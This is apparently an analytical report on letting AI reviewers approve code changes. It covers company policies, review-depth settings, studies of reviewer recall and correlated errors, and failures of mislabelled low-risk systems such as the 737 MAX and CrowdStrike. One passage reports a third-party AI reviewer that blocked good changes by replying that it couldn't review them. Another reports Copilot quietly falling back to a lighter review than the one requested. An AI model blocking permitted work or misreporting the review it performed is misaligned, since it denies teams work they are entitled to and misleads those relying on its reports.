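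Rewind, a company that backs up other companies' data, rejects size as a measure of risk. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-line change that adds an index to a database table with 50 million rows. That change could lock the table and bring down the service, while a 3,000-line file regenerated by a program may be almost harmless. North is right that size is a poor measure, and a limit on it can also encourage engineers to split one risky change into four that look safe. Small changes do have an advantage when something goes wrong, but only if the team can undo them, which is often hard after a database change.

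Rewind's AI reviewers report what they find, and a short conventional program then decides whether the change needs a person. Engineers can test that program and explain its decisions to an auditor. The program requires a person to review changes to certain files, whatever the AI reviewers find. For a time, Rewind also used a second company's AI as a required check, but it blocked good changes by replying that it couldn't review them. Its comments are now only advice. This suggests that paddo's remedy for shared blind spots is less simple in practice.

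Before enforcing any decisions, Rewind ran the system for a week and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The company had decided to go ahead if people agreed with at least 90% of the AI's approvals, and they agreed with about 99%. But human reviewers approve most changes. If they approve 97% of changes, they will agree with 97% of an AI's approvals even if it chooses them at random. Rewind would learn more by counting how many human-rejected changes the AI would have approved.

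About 40% of Rewind's changes qualified for automatic approval in that week and the one after it, and none led to a revert or an incident. North acknowledges that the sample is small. At roughly 40 changes each working day, two weeks would produce about 160 automatic approvals. Many of the approved changes were one-line updates to a new version of an internal library that engineers had already tested, so the share that qualifies will probably fall as Rewind extends the system to more of its code.

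### What each company keeps for people

| Company or team | Changes that always need a person | Main test for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (RADAR) | Open-source code, code under financial-reporting law, code that requires extra reviews, barred runbooks and files | Risk score and AI review |
| Claude Code team | Billing, the updater and the automated tests | A classifier that requires zero, one or two people |
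| Intercom | Changes that are too large, complex or broad | Review by several AI agents |
| Rewind | Authentication, permissions, secrets, encryption, infrastructure, and the rules for approving changes | AI findings and a fixed set of rules |

Rewind's list is closest to the safety standards because it is based on how much harm a failure could do. Meta's general exclusions come largely from legal and organisational requirements, and the company leaves most other decisions to the risk score, the AI reviewer and lists of barred files. A change to login code could therefore be eligible to skip human review at Meta if the file is not on one of those lists, while Rewind always sends such a change to a person. Intercom's published rules exclude changes by their size and complexity, not by what the code does.

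A list of protected files is cruder than a risk score, because even a spelling correction in the encryption code goes to a busy expert. But it doesn't depend on a model's estimate of rare events, and most companies have far fewer past incidents to learn from than Meta does. For a company of Rewind's size, a list checked by engineers is probably the better place to start. Rewind had an AI propose the protected files for each repository, and engineers then removed some and added others that the AI had missed.

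Rewind also lets its AI reviewer approve changes that an AI agent submits, but a person has to press the button to merge them. This makes a person responsible for every change, although pressing a button takes much less effort than reading the code. Meta's RADAR has no such step for software-written changes, which land automatically unless somebody objects during the delay.

### A trial of removing human review

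Any company with enough changes could measure what it loses by removing human review. Meta, for example, could randomly assign each change that RADAR approves to land unread either to do so or to go to a human reviewer first. The reviewers should not know that RADAR had approved the change, because they might then skim it. RADAR's selection could not explain a difference between the two groups, since it would have approved every change in both.

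Meta would need to count every change in its original group, including those that reviewers rejected. If it left out rejected changes because they never landed, it would miss the incidents that reviewers prevented, which are the benefit it was trying to measure.

Incidents are so rare among these changes that a trial measuring incident rates would have to be very large. If unread changes cause one incident in 30,000 and human review would halve that, Meta would need about 1.4 million changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. This would take about six months at RADAR's peak rate, and people would have to review 1.4 million changes that RADAR is meant to handle without them.

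Reverts are more common, so they would give an answer sooner. If Meta reverts 0.5% of unread changes and human review would lower that to 0.4%, about 70,000 changes in each group would be enough. The 0.5% figure is about the rate for AI-written backend code at Intercom. Meta could also restrict the trial to changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk, where review is more likely to make a difference than among the safest changes. The result would show whether relaxing the threshold was wise.

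An audit sample, in which people review a random selection of the approved changes and record every fault they find, takes even less effort. If experienced reviewers carefully read 3,000 of RADAR's approved changes and found nothing that could have caused an incident, at most about one such change in 1,000 is likely to contain a serious fault that people can find by reading. That limit is still loose for changes that may cause only one incident per 30,000 changes. But if the reviewers found ten serious faults, Meta would know within a few weeks that it had stopped requiring human review of these changes too soon.

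## Can an AI reviewer be told how hard to look, and does it comply?

A company that lets some changes merge without human review usually relies on an AI reviewer instead. It can also use settings to make the reviewer look more closely at some code. Vendors describe these settings in detail, but there is much less evidence on whether they help the reviewer find important defects.

### How an AI review runs

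Suppose a developer at the online shop submits a change to the code that issues refunds. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review service, describes how several AI agents then read the edited lines and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. One agent might suspect that the shop would pay a refund twice if the bank replied late. A verification step checks each suspicion against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. The service then merges duplicates, ranks the findings by severity, and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line. The average review takes 20 minutes.

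The service labels each finding as Important (a bug the developer should fix before merging), a nit (a minor problem), or pre-existing (a bug that was already in the code). By default, the agents look for bugs that would break the running product, not for untidy formatting or missing tests. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), they read the code without building or running it, so the shop still needs its automated tests.

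### Choosing when and how deeply to review

An administrator can set reviews to run only when a developer first submits a change, at submission and after every new version, or only on request. If a developer revises a change five times, the second option means six reviews instead of one.

The administrator also sets a review level for each repository, choosing from what Anthropic calls Quick, Standard and Deep. The service chooses the models itself, so Deep presumably uses more agents or stronger models. This setting is awkward for a company that keeps payment code and maintenance scripts in one repository, because both get the same level.

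GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes a more flexible system, in which a developer can choose a review level of Lite, Balanced or Max for a single change. In November GitHub added an Adaptive option, which picks the level from the complexity and risk of each change, up to a maximum that the company sets. GitHub's examples are Lite for a documentation update and Max for a change to login code. Adaptive suits a repository whose changes vary in risk, provided Copilot's risk estimates are accurate. Each review shows the level Adaptive picked, so a team can check a few dozen to see whether it agrees with the choices.

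Copilot doesn't always complete the review that a team asks for. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested Copilot on 30 pull requests. On one of them, the full review did not start, so Copilot fell back to its lightest setting, and later requests produced no review. One failure in 30 is too little evidence to tell how common this is, but a company that merges changes based on an AI review should block the merge until it has a record that the requested review took place.

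### Strict on payments, lenient on scripts

Anthropic's customers can give more detailed instructions in REVIEW.md, a text file at the top level of the repository. The shop's might look like this:

```
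## What counts as Important
- payments/: any way to charge or refund a wrong amount,
  to do either twice, or to reveal card details
- everywhere else: bugs that stop customers from ordering

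## Always check in payments/
- what happens if the same request arrives twice
- that a test covers every change to refunds

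## Evidence
- payments/: report a suspicion even if you can't confirm it,
  and mark it "unconfirmed"
- everywhere else: give an input that makes the code fail

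## Scripts
- scripts/: report only severe bugs that you are sure of

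## Nits
- at most three per review, and none in scripts/
```

Suppose a change makes both the refund code and a cleanup script retry after a timeout without checking whether the first attempt worked. In the refund code, this could pay a customer $80 twice, so the reviewer should report it as Important. In the script, the retry tries to delete a file that is already gone, so the reviewer should post nothing. If an agent also suspects that the refund code rounds some currencies wrongly but can't find an example, it should report this as unconfirmed, although it would drop the same suspicion about any other folder.

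Anthropic recommends evidence requirements as a way to cut false positives. It makes sense to demand less evidence in payment code than elsewhere, because a missed defect there does far more harm than a false alarm that takes someone a few minutes to check.

A team can't be sure that its own review rules will override the service's defaults. In August, Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation described REVIEW.md, the file that holds the team's rules, as taking precedence over the default guidance. By October, it described the agents that find and verify bugs as receiving the file alongside that guidance.

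The service also guards against careless or dishonest edits to the file. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it applies rules that lower a finding's severity, exclude folders or limit nits only if they are in the main version of the code and the repository protects that version. As with Claude Approvals, a change therefore can't loosen its own review. But if the service can't confirm the protection, it ignores the whole file, including the shop's strict payment rules. The shop can check for this by submitting a refund change without a test, which the reviewer would let pass if it were ignoring the file.

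Developers can also ask Claude Code to review their work before they submit it. This local review used to ignore REVIEW.md but has followed it since the 30 November release, as Start Debugging's *Claude Code 2.1.333* (2026) reports.

A person should approve any change to the instruction file. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) classified review comments on files of instructions for AI agents. Human reviewers were more likely to ask whether an instruction was true, complete or out of date, while AI reviewers concentrated on formatting and syntax. If the shop moved refund code into the scripts folder, an AI reviewer might well check the formatting of the rule for that folder and miss that the rule now hides refund bugs.

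### Looking less and reporting less

Some settings change how much work the reviewer does, while others only change what it reports.

| Setting | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Review every new version | More reviews |
| Level | Deep instead of Quick | More work in each review |
| Extra check | Look for repeated requests | The agents search for something they might have ignored |
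| Evidence requirement | Give an input that fails | More work on each finding, and fewer findings reported |
| Severity definition | Style is never Important | The same findings with different labels |
| Limit on nits | At most three | The same search with a shorter report |
| Skip rule | Report nothing in generated files | No findings from those files, though the agents may still read them |

People who are told to ignore the scripts have more time for the payment code. The same may not be true of an AI reviewer, because a rule about what to report may not change what it searches. Even if the AI reviewer does skip the scripts, the company may only get a cheaper review, so it has to ask for a closer look at the payment code if it wants one.

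Settings that only shorten the report save readers time, but they can't correct a reviewer that is working on the wrong thing. InfoQ mentions a reviewer on the Claude Code team that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A rule against reporting pre-existing bugs would have hidden the comments without recovering the effort. InfoQ also mentions a change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. For such cases, Anthropic suggests that the reviewer post only Important findings after its first review, which would give the developer fewer reasons to start another round.

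### What a review costs

In March 2026, Anthropic said a review costs $15 to $25 on average, and its October documentation gives the same range. Suppose a $20 review catches a third of all defects. If a defect in the payment code costs the shop $20,000 on average, the review is worth buying if the chance of a defect is above 0.3%. If a defect in the sales report costs $200, the chance has to be above 30%.

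These prices force large companies to ration AI review too. Wang reports that more than 30,000 changes a day landed in Anthropic's main shared repository in September. Reviewing them all at the list price would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day.

Simpler reviews cost far less than those from Anthropic's service. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) paid an average of about nine cents per review with Claude Opus 5.5 and less than half a cent with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The comparison is rough because they used a single agent on fairly self-contained patches. Still, a company could buy more than 200 of those Opus reviews for the price of one from the service, so it should find out what the more expensive review adds.

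### Why counting findings is not enough

When Anthropic launched the service in March, it reported results from its own use. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes with over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 findings per change, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines, averaging 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

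None of these figures measures recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer makes 50 correct findings in 100 changes. Its recall is 83% if the changes contain 60 defects, but only 10% if they contain 500. Measuring recall therefore requires knowing how many defects the changes contain.

The reviewer finds fewer problems per line in large changes than in small ones. It averages 0.5 findings in changes of fewer than 50 lines, which is more than 10 per thousand lines, and 7.5 findings in changes of more than 1,000 lines, which is fewer than 7.5 per thousand. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with fewer bugs, or the reviewer may miss more in them, as human reviewers seem to when a change has many files.

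The low share of findings marked incorrect has a similar weakness, because an engineer who ignores a doubtful comment may not bother to mark it. Even perfect precision would not show how many defects the reviewer missed. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

### Tests with known defects

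Pereira and colleagues tested AI reviewers on bugs that developers of open-source Python projects had already fixed. For each bug, they found the pull request that introduced it and asked the AI reviewers to review that pull request. This gave them 174 changes, each with one known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects, even though the researchers had removed bugs that an AI model judged impossible to detect from the code. These systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are now old models, so the best current ones should do better. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested reviews that go through several rounds, also found consistently low recall in the review tools it tested.

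With the more thorough of two procedures, the systems based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found 46% and 49% of the high-severity defects, compared with 27% and 26% of the medium ones. This is somewhat encouraging for companies that want reviewers to concentrate on serious problems, though two weaker models showed no clear difference.

The more thorough procedure made the model criticise and revise its own review. The same models reviewed the same changes with and without this step, so the comparison in effect tests a setting that changes the work done. The extra step raised detection for every model, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The gain was smallest for GPT-5.2, the strongest single-pass reviewer, and was too small to rule out chance.

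### What more effort buys

Shen, Zhang and Wang tested effort more directly, using 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests in a well-known benchmark, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, based mainly on stronger tests. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that affects how much a model thinks and how often it uses tools. The reviewers could run code but had no internet access. The table shows how many wrong patches they rejected.

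| Model | Rejected at low effort | Rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 55 (33%) | 30 of 55 (55%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 55 (35%) | 28 of 55 (51%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 of 55 (22%) | 27 of 55 (49%) |

The difference was statistically significant for Opus and Haiku. The models also seem to have looked harder rather than just rejecting more patches. Most rejections named the defect that the stronger tests had exposed, and higher effort produced more rejections of that kind. Across all settings, the models rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews (about 9%).

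Nearly all of the benefit of raising Opus's effort came from the step from low to medium. At medium effort, Opus rejected 29 wrong patches, one fewer than at high effort, and cost 20% less. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 for about 8% of the price of Opus at medium. The results don't establish which of these two setups was more accurate overall, but a company with many changes to review and little money should try Haiku first.

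Even at the best setting, the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, if the reviewer also rejects 9% of the correct patches, about one in eleven of those it accepts is still wrong. That is a useful improvement but a weak basis for automatic approval. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI review as a gate, so they had no obvious reason to make the results look bad.

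For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checks, so a reviewer who accepted one of them may have been right. Without those patches, the advantage of high effort is no longer established for any of the models, although the remaining 23 wrong patches are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

### Looking harder or just complaining more

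A strict instruction could raise recall in two ways. The reviewer might examine the code more thoroughly, or it might examine it as before and report weaker suspicions. Suppose 20 of 100 payment changes have a defect, and the reviewer normally catches 8 and raises 10 false alarms. With the strict instruction, it catches 12. If it still raises 10 false alarms, it is looking harder. If it now raises 30, it may only be reporting weaker suspicions, and someone has to read the extra comments.

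Some evidence suggests that a prompt's wording mostly affects how readily an AI reviewer flags code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises a study by Shahriar and colleagues in which eight models judged whether functions had vulnerabilities. The researchers added information about the code's author, the purpose of the task, or the result of an earlier automated check. This affected all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code, not how well they separated vulnerable code from safe code. A heading that calls the payment code critical might easily have the same effect.

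Asking an AI reviewer for more evidence can also make it reject more correct code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave six models short programs to review. When the models only had to give a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of the correct programs. When they also had to explain any problem and propose a fix, they rejected 5.9%. They missed about 1% of the buggy programs either way. Asking for explanations and fixes did make the correct rejections more useful, because 93% of the proposed fixes passed the tests.

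Farrag repeated an experiment from Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which had found a much larger effect. In one set of programs, asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut missed bugs from 19 to none but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. Farrag discovered that the tests released with that set never ran their own checks, so some of the "correct" programs were faulty, which makes Farrag's smaller figures more trustworthy.

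Requiring evidence probably reduces false positives only if something enforces the requirement, which would explain why Farrag's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice that evidence requirements cut false positives. Farrag's models had to supply evidence for whatever they reported, but nothing removed the findings with poor evidence. Anthropic's service has a verification step that can drop such findings.

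Farrag's 1% also shows how much results depend on the task. Models that miss almost no bugs in a short function can miss half of them in a patch to a real project, so a vendor's score on short programs is a poor guide to how well a model will review a team's code.

Instructions in a long list may weaken each other. Anthropic warns that a long REVIEW.md dilutes the rules that matter most. Qodo, which sells AI code review, says it first told its model to look for critical bugs and then for style problems, but later got better results by removing distractions such as style instead of ranking them below bugs. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, not controlled tests, but the shop could easily test the advice by deleting its rule about nits and seeing whether the reviewer finds more refund bugs.

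### How to test a path rule

There seems to be no public test of REVIEW.md, folder-specific rules, or the Quick, Standard and Deep review levels on a fixed set of changes with known defects. Shen and colleagues varied a model's effort, which is a related but different setting.

A good test would use about 200 changes with one known serious defect each and 100 that experts have checked carefully and believe to be sound. The code should be private, because models may remember the history of a public project. The testers would put identical copies of each change in two folders, `payments` and `scripts`. They would have the AI reviewer check every copy at each of the three levels, with and without a file like the shop's.

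Since the code is identical, only the rules and the folder names could explain a difference between the folders. If the strict rules work as intended, recall in `payments` should rise without a large rise in false alarms. If both rise together, the reviewer is probably just flagging more code, whether or not it is defective. The testers should also record what the agents found before the service dropped any findings, to show whether the reviewer missed the defects in `scripts` or found them and didn't report them, as the rules require. Another round with 200 lines of irrelevant rules in the file would measure dilution.

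This comes to 3,600 reviews, or about $72,000 at $20 each, excluding the extra round. With 55 wrong patches, Shen and colleagues could estimate the difference between two settings to within about nine percentage points, and 200 defects would roughly halve that margin. A cheaper first attempt at measuring recall could use Pereira's 174 changes, but they include no sound changes for measuring false alarms. The 350 pull requests in *SWE-PRBench* (2026) would be less suitable because the answer key consists of human reviewers' comments and so omits any defect they missed.

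A single company could run a simpler test by taking 50 past changes that caused incidents and 50 that did not, and reviewing each at both Quick and Deep. For about $4,000, it would learn whether Deep is worth buying for its own code.

### The same review, run again

Any test of whether an AI reviewer follows instructions about how hard to look has to allow for chance, because the reviewer can give different answers about the same code. *VeeReview* (2026) had a model score 19 pull requests three times under identical conditions, and only five got the same overall score every time. The model was fairly small, and stronger models may be more consistent. But a rule that approves a change when an AI reviewer scores it highly enough, like the one in Meta's RADAR, could approve the change on one run and reject it on the next.

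Repeated AI scans of the same code agree more on some kinds of findings than others. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk had models scan the same code for vulnerabilities five times. Of the 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five scans, compared with 14% of the 161 that did not match. Half of the unmatched findings appeared only once. Snyk has an interest in treating its scanner as the standard, and some of the unmatched findings may be real vulnerabilities that it missed. Still, a finding that appears in one of five scans needs more checking than one that appears in all five.

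*SWR-Bench* (2025) found more variation in ordinary reviews. Across five runs of one model, only 27 of the problems it correctly identified appeared in every run. Merging the reports from several runs improved the overall score, which combines recall and precision.

The shop could therefore have its payment code checked more thoroughly by running the same review three times, without relying on the reviewer to follow instructions. This helps only if the runs miss different defects. If each run has an independent 50% chance of finding each defect, three runs will find 87.5% of the defects on average. If every run finds the same half, three runs will find no more defects than a single run.

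### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

The same problem arises when a company adds a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, together they miss 9%. But suppose neither can see 20 of every 100 defects, and each independently misses 10 of the other 80. Each still misses 30%, but together they miss about 21%.

Whether the two reviewers share blind spots can decide whether the second review is worth its price. Suppose defects in a month's payment changes would cost the shop $10,000, and the first reviewer catches all but $3,000 worth. An independent second reviewer would save another $2,100, while the one with shared blind spots would save only $875. If the second review costs $1,000 a month, it is worth buying only from the independent reviewer.

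*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are likely to share blind spots because they have similar designs and training data. A reviewer that sees only the code, without a separate specification, also has nothing to check it against. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives it some support, finding that models made correlated errors, especially if they came from the same developer or were individually accurate. A company that buys the two most accurate reviewers may therefore get two that fail on the same code.

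That study relied largely on multiple-choice questions. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on code review itself, using 150 samples of code. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. If the models' results were independent, five models that all succeeded on 55 samples would all fail on close to none. Some samples were evidently hard for every model, including models from different companies.

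A second reviewer can therefore look better than it is. The second model in paddo's log found bugs that Claude had missed, but Claude might have found some of them on a second run. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews by the same model shared only 52% of their findings, so a second run by any model will usually produce something new. The log has no second run by Claude, so it is weak evidence that a different model is better than another run of the same one.

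Different kinds of checks are less likely to miss the same bug. An automated test that sends the same refund request twice will catch a double payment even if no model detects the bug in the code. A person who knows how the bank behaves may catch it too, though probably less often after reading an AI review that reported no problems.

### Ranking files before searching them

An AI model can also search code that nobody is changing, which is how many security audits work. Searching every file in a large system thoroughly is expensive, so the model needs a starting point. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities, it first had the model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain defects.

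Suppose the shop has 1,000 files containing 50 vulnerabilities, and a thorough search costs $20 a file and finds half of the vulnerabilities in the files it covers. With $4,000, the shop can search 200 files. If it chooses them at random, they will contain about ten vulnerabilities, and the search will find about five. If the 200 files that the model ranks highest contain 30, the search will find 15. Searching all 1,000 files would find 25 but cost $20,000.

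This kind of ranking needs no record of past failures, which is an advantage for vulnerabilities because companies know of so few. The model can instead read the code and identify, for example, files that handle data from strangers. But the ranking is also an AI model's judgement, so it can miss the same things as the search that follows. If the model doesn't recognize why a file is dangerous, it will probably rank the file low, and it would probably have missed the vulnerability even if it had searched that file.

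Ranking mistakes therefore do less harm than they seem to, as long as the shop uses the same model for both steps. But they leave behind the vulnerabilities this model is worst at detecting, and an attacker may use a different model. The shop could check by searching a random 100 of the 800 low-ranked files. In this example, those 100 files would contain two or three vulnerabilities on average, and a search that finds half of them on average would come back empty more than a quarter of the time. A larger sample would help, and so would having another company's model or a person do the search.

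## What goes wrong when code is wrongly labelled low-risk?

A company checks low-risk code least, so if the label is wrong, nobody may notice. Some labels are wrong from the start, and others become outdated when the code is put to a new use. A label can also be right but make no difference because nobody does the checks it calls for. Each problem needs a different remedy, so it helps to work out which one caused a given failure.

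### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight-control software. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to lift the nose in certain fast manoeuvres. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had one sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

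Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). That is two grades below "catastrophic", and regulators tolerate major failures about 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on one sensor, because FAA guidance requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Indonesian investigators, quoted by the aviation website AirInsight, found that Boeing did not have to analyse failures more rigorously under the "major" rating.

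The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving and correct it within about four seconds. To test the rating, Boeing had pilots respond in a simulator to a stabilizer that began moving by itself. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator therefore had a much easier problem to diagnose.

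In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. It also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) reports that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, contrasts the "relatively benign" early version of MCAS with the "much more aggressive" later one.

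According to the panel, MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. It would reach the old limit in about 2.2 seconds, before Boeing expected pilots to respond, so the first movement would be the same size whether the pilot was slow or quick. Under the new limit, the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, but would keep moving for more than nine seconds if the pilot did nothing. Raising the limit therefore made the assumption about pilots' reactions much more important.

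Accounts differ on whether Boeing reconsidered the rating. The NTSB writes that pilots assessed the enlarged version in a simulator and that the rating stayed the same. But the *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concludes that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what single or multiple failures could do. According to AirlineRatings, an airline safety website, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in a simulator. Boeing probably repeated some simulator tests without redoing the failure analysis, and nobody seems to have simulated a faulty sensor.

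Boeing already had evidence that its assumption could be wrong. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing employee acting on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. After a test flight in 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that it probably wasn't.

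The FAA was in a poor position to correct the rating. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* describes a revised assessment from 2016 that rated the failure as catastrophic if the pilot took longer than ten seconds to react, but Boeing did not submit it to the FAA. The FAA engineer who recommended delegating oversight of MCAS to Boeing did not know that the system had become more powerful. By March 2017, the FAA had delegated all 91 of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, compared with 28 of 87 in late 2013. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports the Inspector General's explanation that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one.

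The "major" rating was outdated after the enlargement, and the 2012 test suggests it may have been wrong from the start. Repeating the classification in 2016 was not enough, because a new assessment based on the same assumption will tend to produce the same result.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. The company's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

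CrowdStrike released new program code cautiously. Its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* describes automated tests, a trial by the company's own employees, a release to early adopters, and only then a general release. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The July update was Rapid Response Content, which tells Falcon how to recognise new kinds of attack. A program called the Content Validator checked updates of this kind before release (CrowdStrike, 2024). But they did not go through the trials and staged release that new program code did, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post-mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way*.

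The update used 21 fields to describe an attack, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first value, it read memory outside the list. Falcon could not handle the resulting error, so Windows crashed, as Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* explains. Earlier updates of this kind worked because they accepted any value in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read one. The validator should have rejected the July update, but a bug in the validator let it through.

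CrowdStrike had a good reason for a faster route. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a week of trials would leave customers exposed to attacks that the company already knew how to detect. But an hour's trial on a small share of computers would have added little delay.

In August, the company still described the content as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2024). This is accurate but a poor guide to the file's risk, because a program in the kernel acts on its contents. The low-risk label was therefore wrong from the start. Review rules that send code to a person but let settings through have the same weakness. Under such rules, someone could change a discount in the online shop from 10% to 100% without review by editing one number in a settings file.

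### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that much of the internet uses to encrypt connections. In April 2014, security researchers announced that it had contained a serious vulnerability, known as Heartbleed, for about two years. The fault was in a feature that lets two computers confirm that they are still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. If someone sent a short message but claimed it was long, the server replied with the message and up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

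OpenSSL was rightly seen as important because it was encryption software, but hardly anyone acted on that. Soon after the Heartbleed bug was disclosed, Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, wrote that the project had only one full-time developer and typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. A volunteer had written the faulty code, and one member of the team had reviewed it and missed the mistake. Thousands of companies depended on the library, and each could assume that somebody else was reading it. Raymond's argument that bugs are shallow when enough people look at the code is little help if most people use the code without reading it.

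A company's review rules can easily overlook library code. When developers adopt a new version of a library, they may change only a version number, so any rule based on the size of an edit will treat the update as trivial, even though it can bring in thousands of lines that nobody at the company has read. The company can't review all of them, but it could treat an update to its encryption library as a change to critical code and help pay for a review of the library itself.

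### Why a wrong label can have a clean record

A clean record is weak evidence that a low-risk label is right, particularly when nobody has been looking for faults. None of these failures followed a series of similar ones that might have exposed the wrong label. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before the first crash, CrowdStrike's earlier updates of the same kind had performed as expected, and Heartbleed went unreported for two years.

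Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes to code labelled high-risk and 10,000 to code labelled low-risk, and each group contains 100 serious faults. Engineers often return to the high-risk code and monitor it closely, so the company traces 80 of its faults to the changes that introduced them. In the low-risk code, it traces only 20. The high-risk code now looks four times as dangerous in the company's records, although both groups have the same fault rate. If the company moves even more of its attention to the high-risk code, it may trace fewer faults in the low-risk code and become more confident in the mistaken labels.

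A model trained on these records will repeat the error. Testing it on records held out from training won't reveal the problem, because the same kinds of fault are missing from those. When Meta tested its Diff Risk Score, for example, it could count only incidents that somebody had noticed, investigated and traced to a change. The score may work equally well on other incidents, but nobody can tell from the records.

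This gap is smaller for obvious failures. If a change labelled low-risk takes down the shop's website, the company will investigate regardless of the label. The gap is probably widest for faults that do harm unnoticed, such as a sales report that sends customers' addresses to the wrong company or a vulnerability that no one has yet reported.

### Changing the label when the code changes

A change like the enlargement of MCAS should lead to a new classification. Software companies can detect many such changes automatically. A tool could require a new classification whenever a component starts to read customers' data, sends data outside the company, gets new permissions, or becomes part of something more critical. Such a tool could have stopped the change that first sent the shop's sales report to an outside partner. The shop might then have corrected its estimate of the expected loss.

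A series of small changes is harder to catch. One developer adds customers' names to the report, another adds their addresses, and a third lets managers share it by email. No single change seems to turn the report into something new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found a similar weakness in the FAA's process for modified aircraft, which handled separate changes well but not their cumulative effects. An expiry date on each label would help, because somebody would have to reconsider the label even if nothing seemed to have changed. For a company with 2,000 components, spending 15 minutes checking each one would take 500 hours a year.

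The people who would bear the burden of extra checking should not choose the risk label alone. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing employees decided in June 2013 to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system because they feared that calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A product team with a deadline has a similar reason to call its code low-risk. Someone outside the team should confirm a low label and ask what would happen if the main assumption behind it were false. For MCAS, they could have asked what would happen if pilots took ten seconds to respond.

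### Reviewing the rules themselves

An edit to the classification rules can do more harm than most edits to the product. Suppose a developer at the shop changes one line of the rules so that the refund folder counts as low-risk. Nothing breaks and every test passes. Over the next year, developers merge 500 changes to the refund code without review, and 1% of them contain a fault that a reviewer would have caught. At $20,000 each, the five faults cost the shop $100,000.

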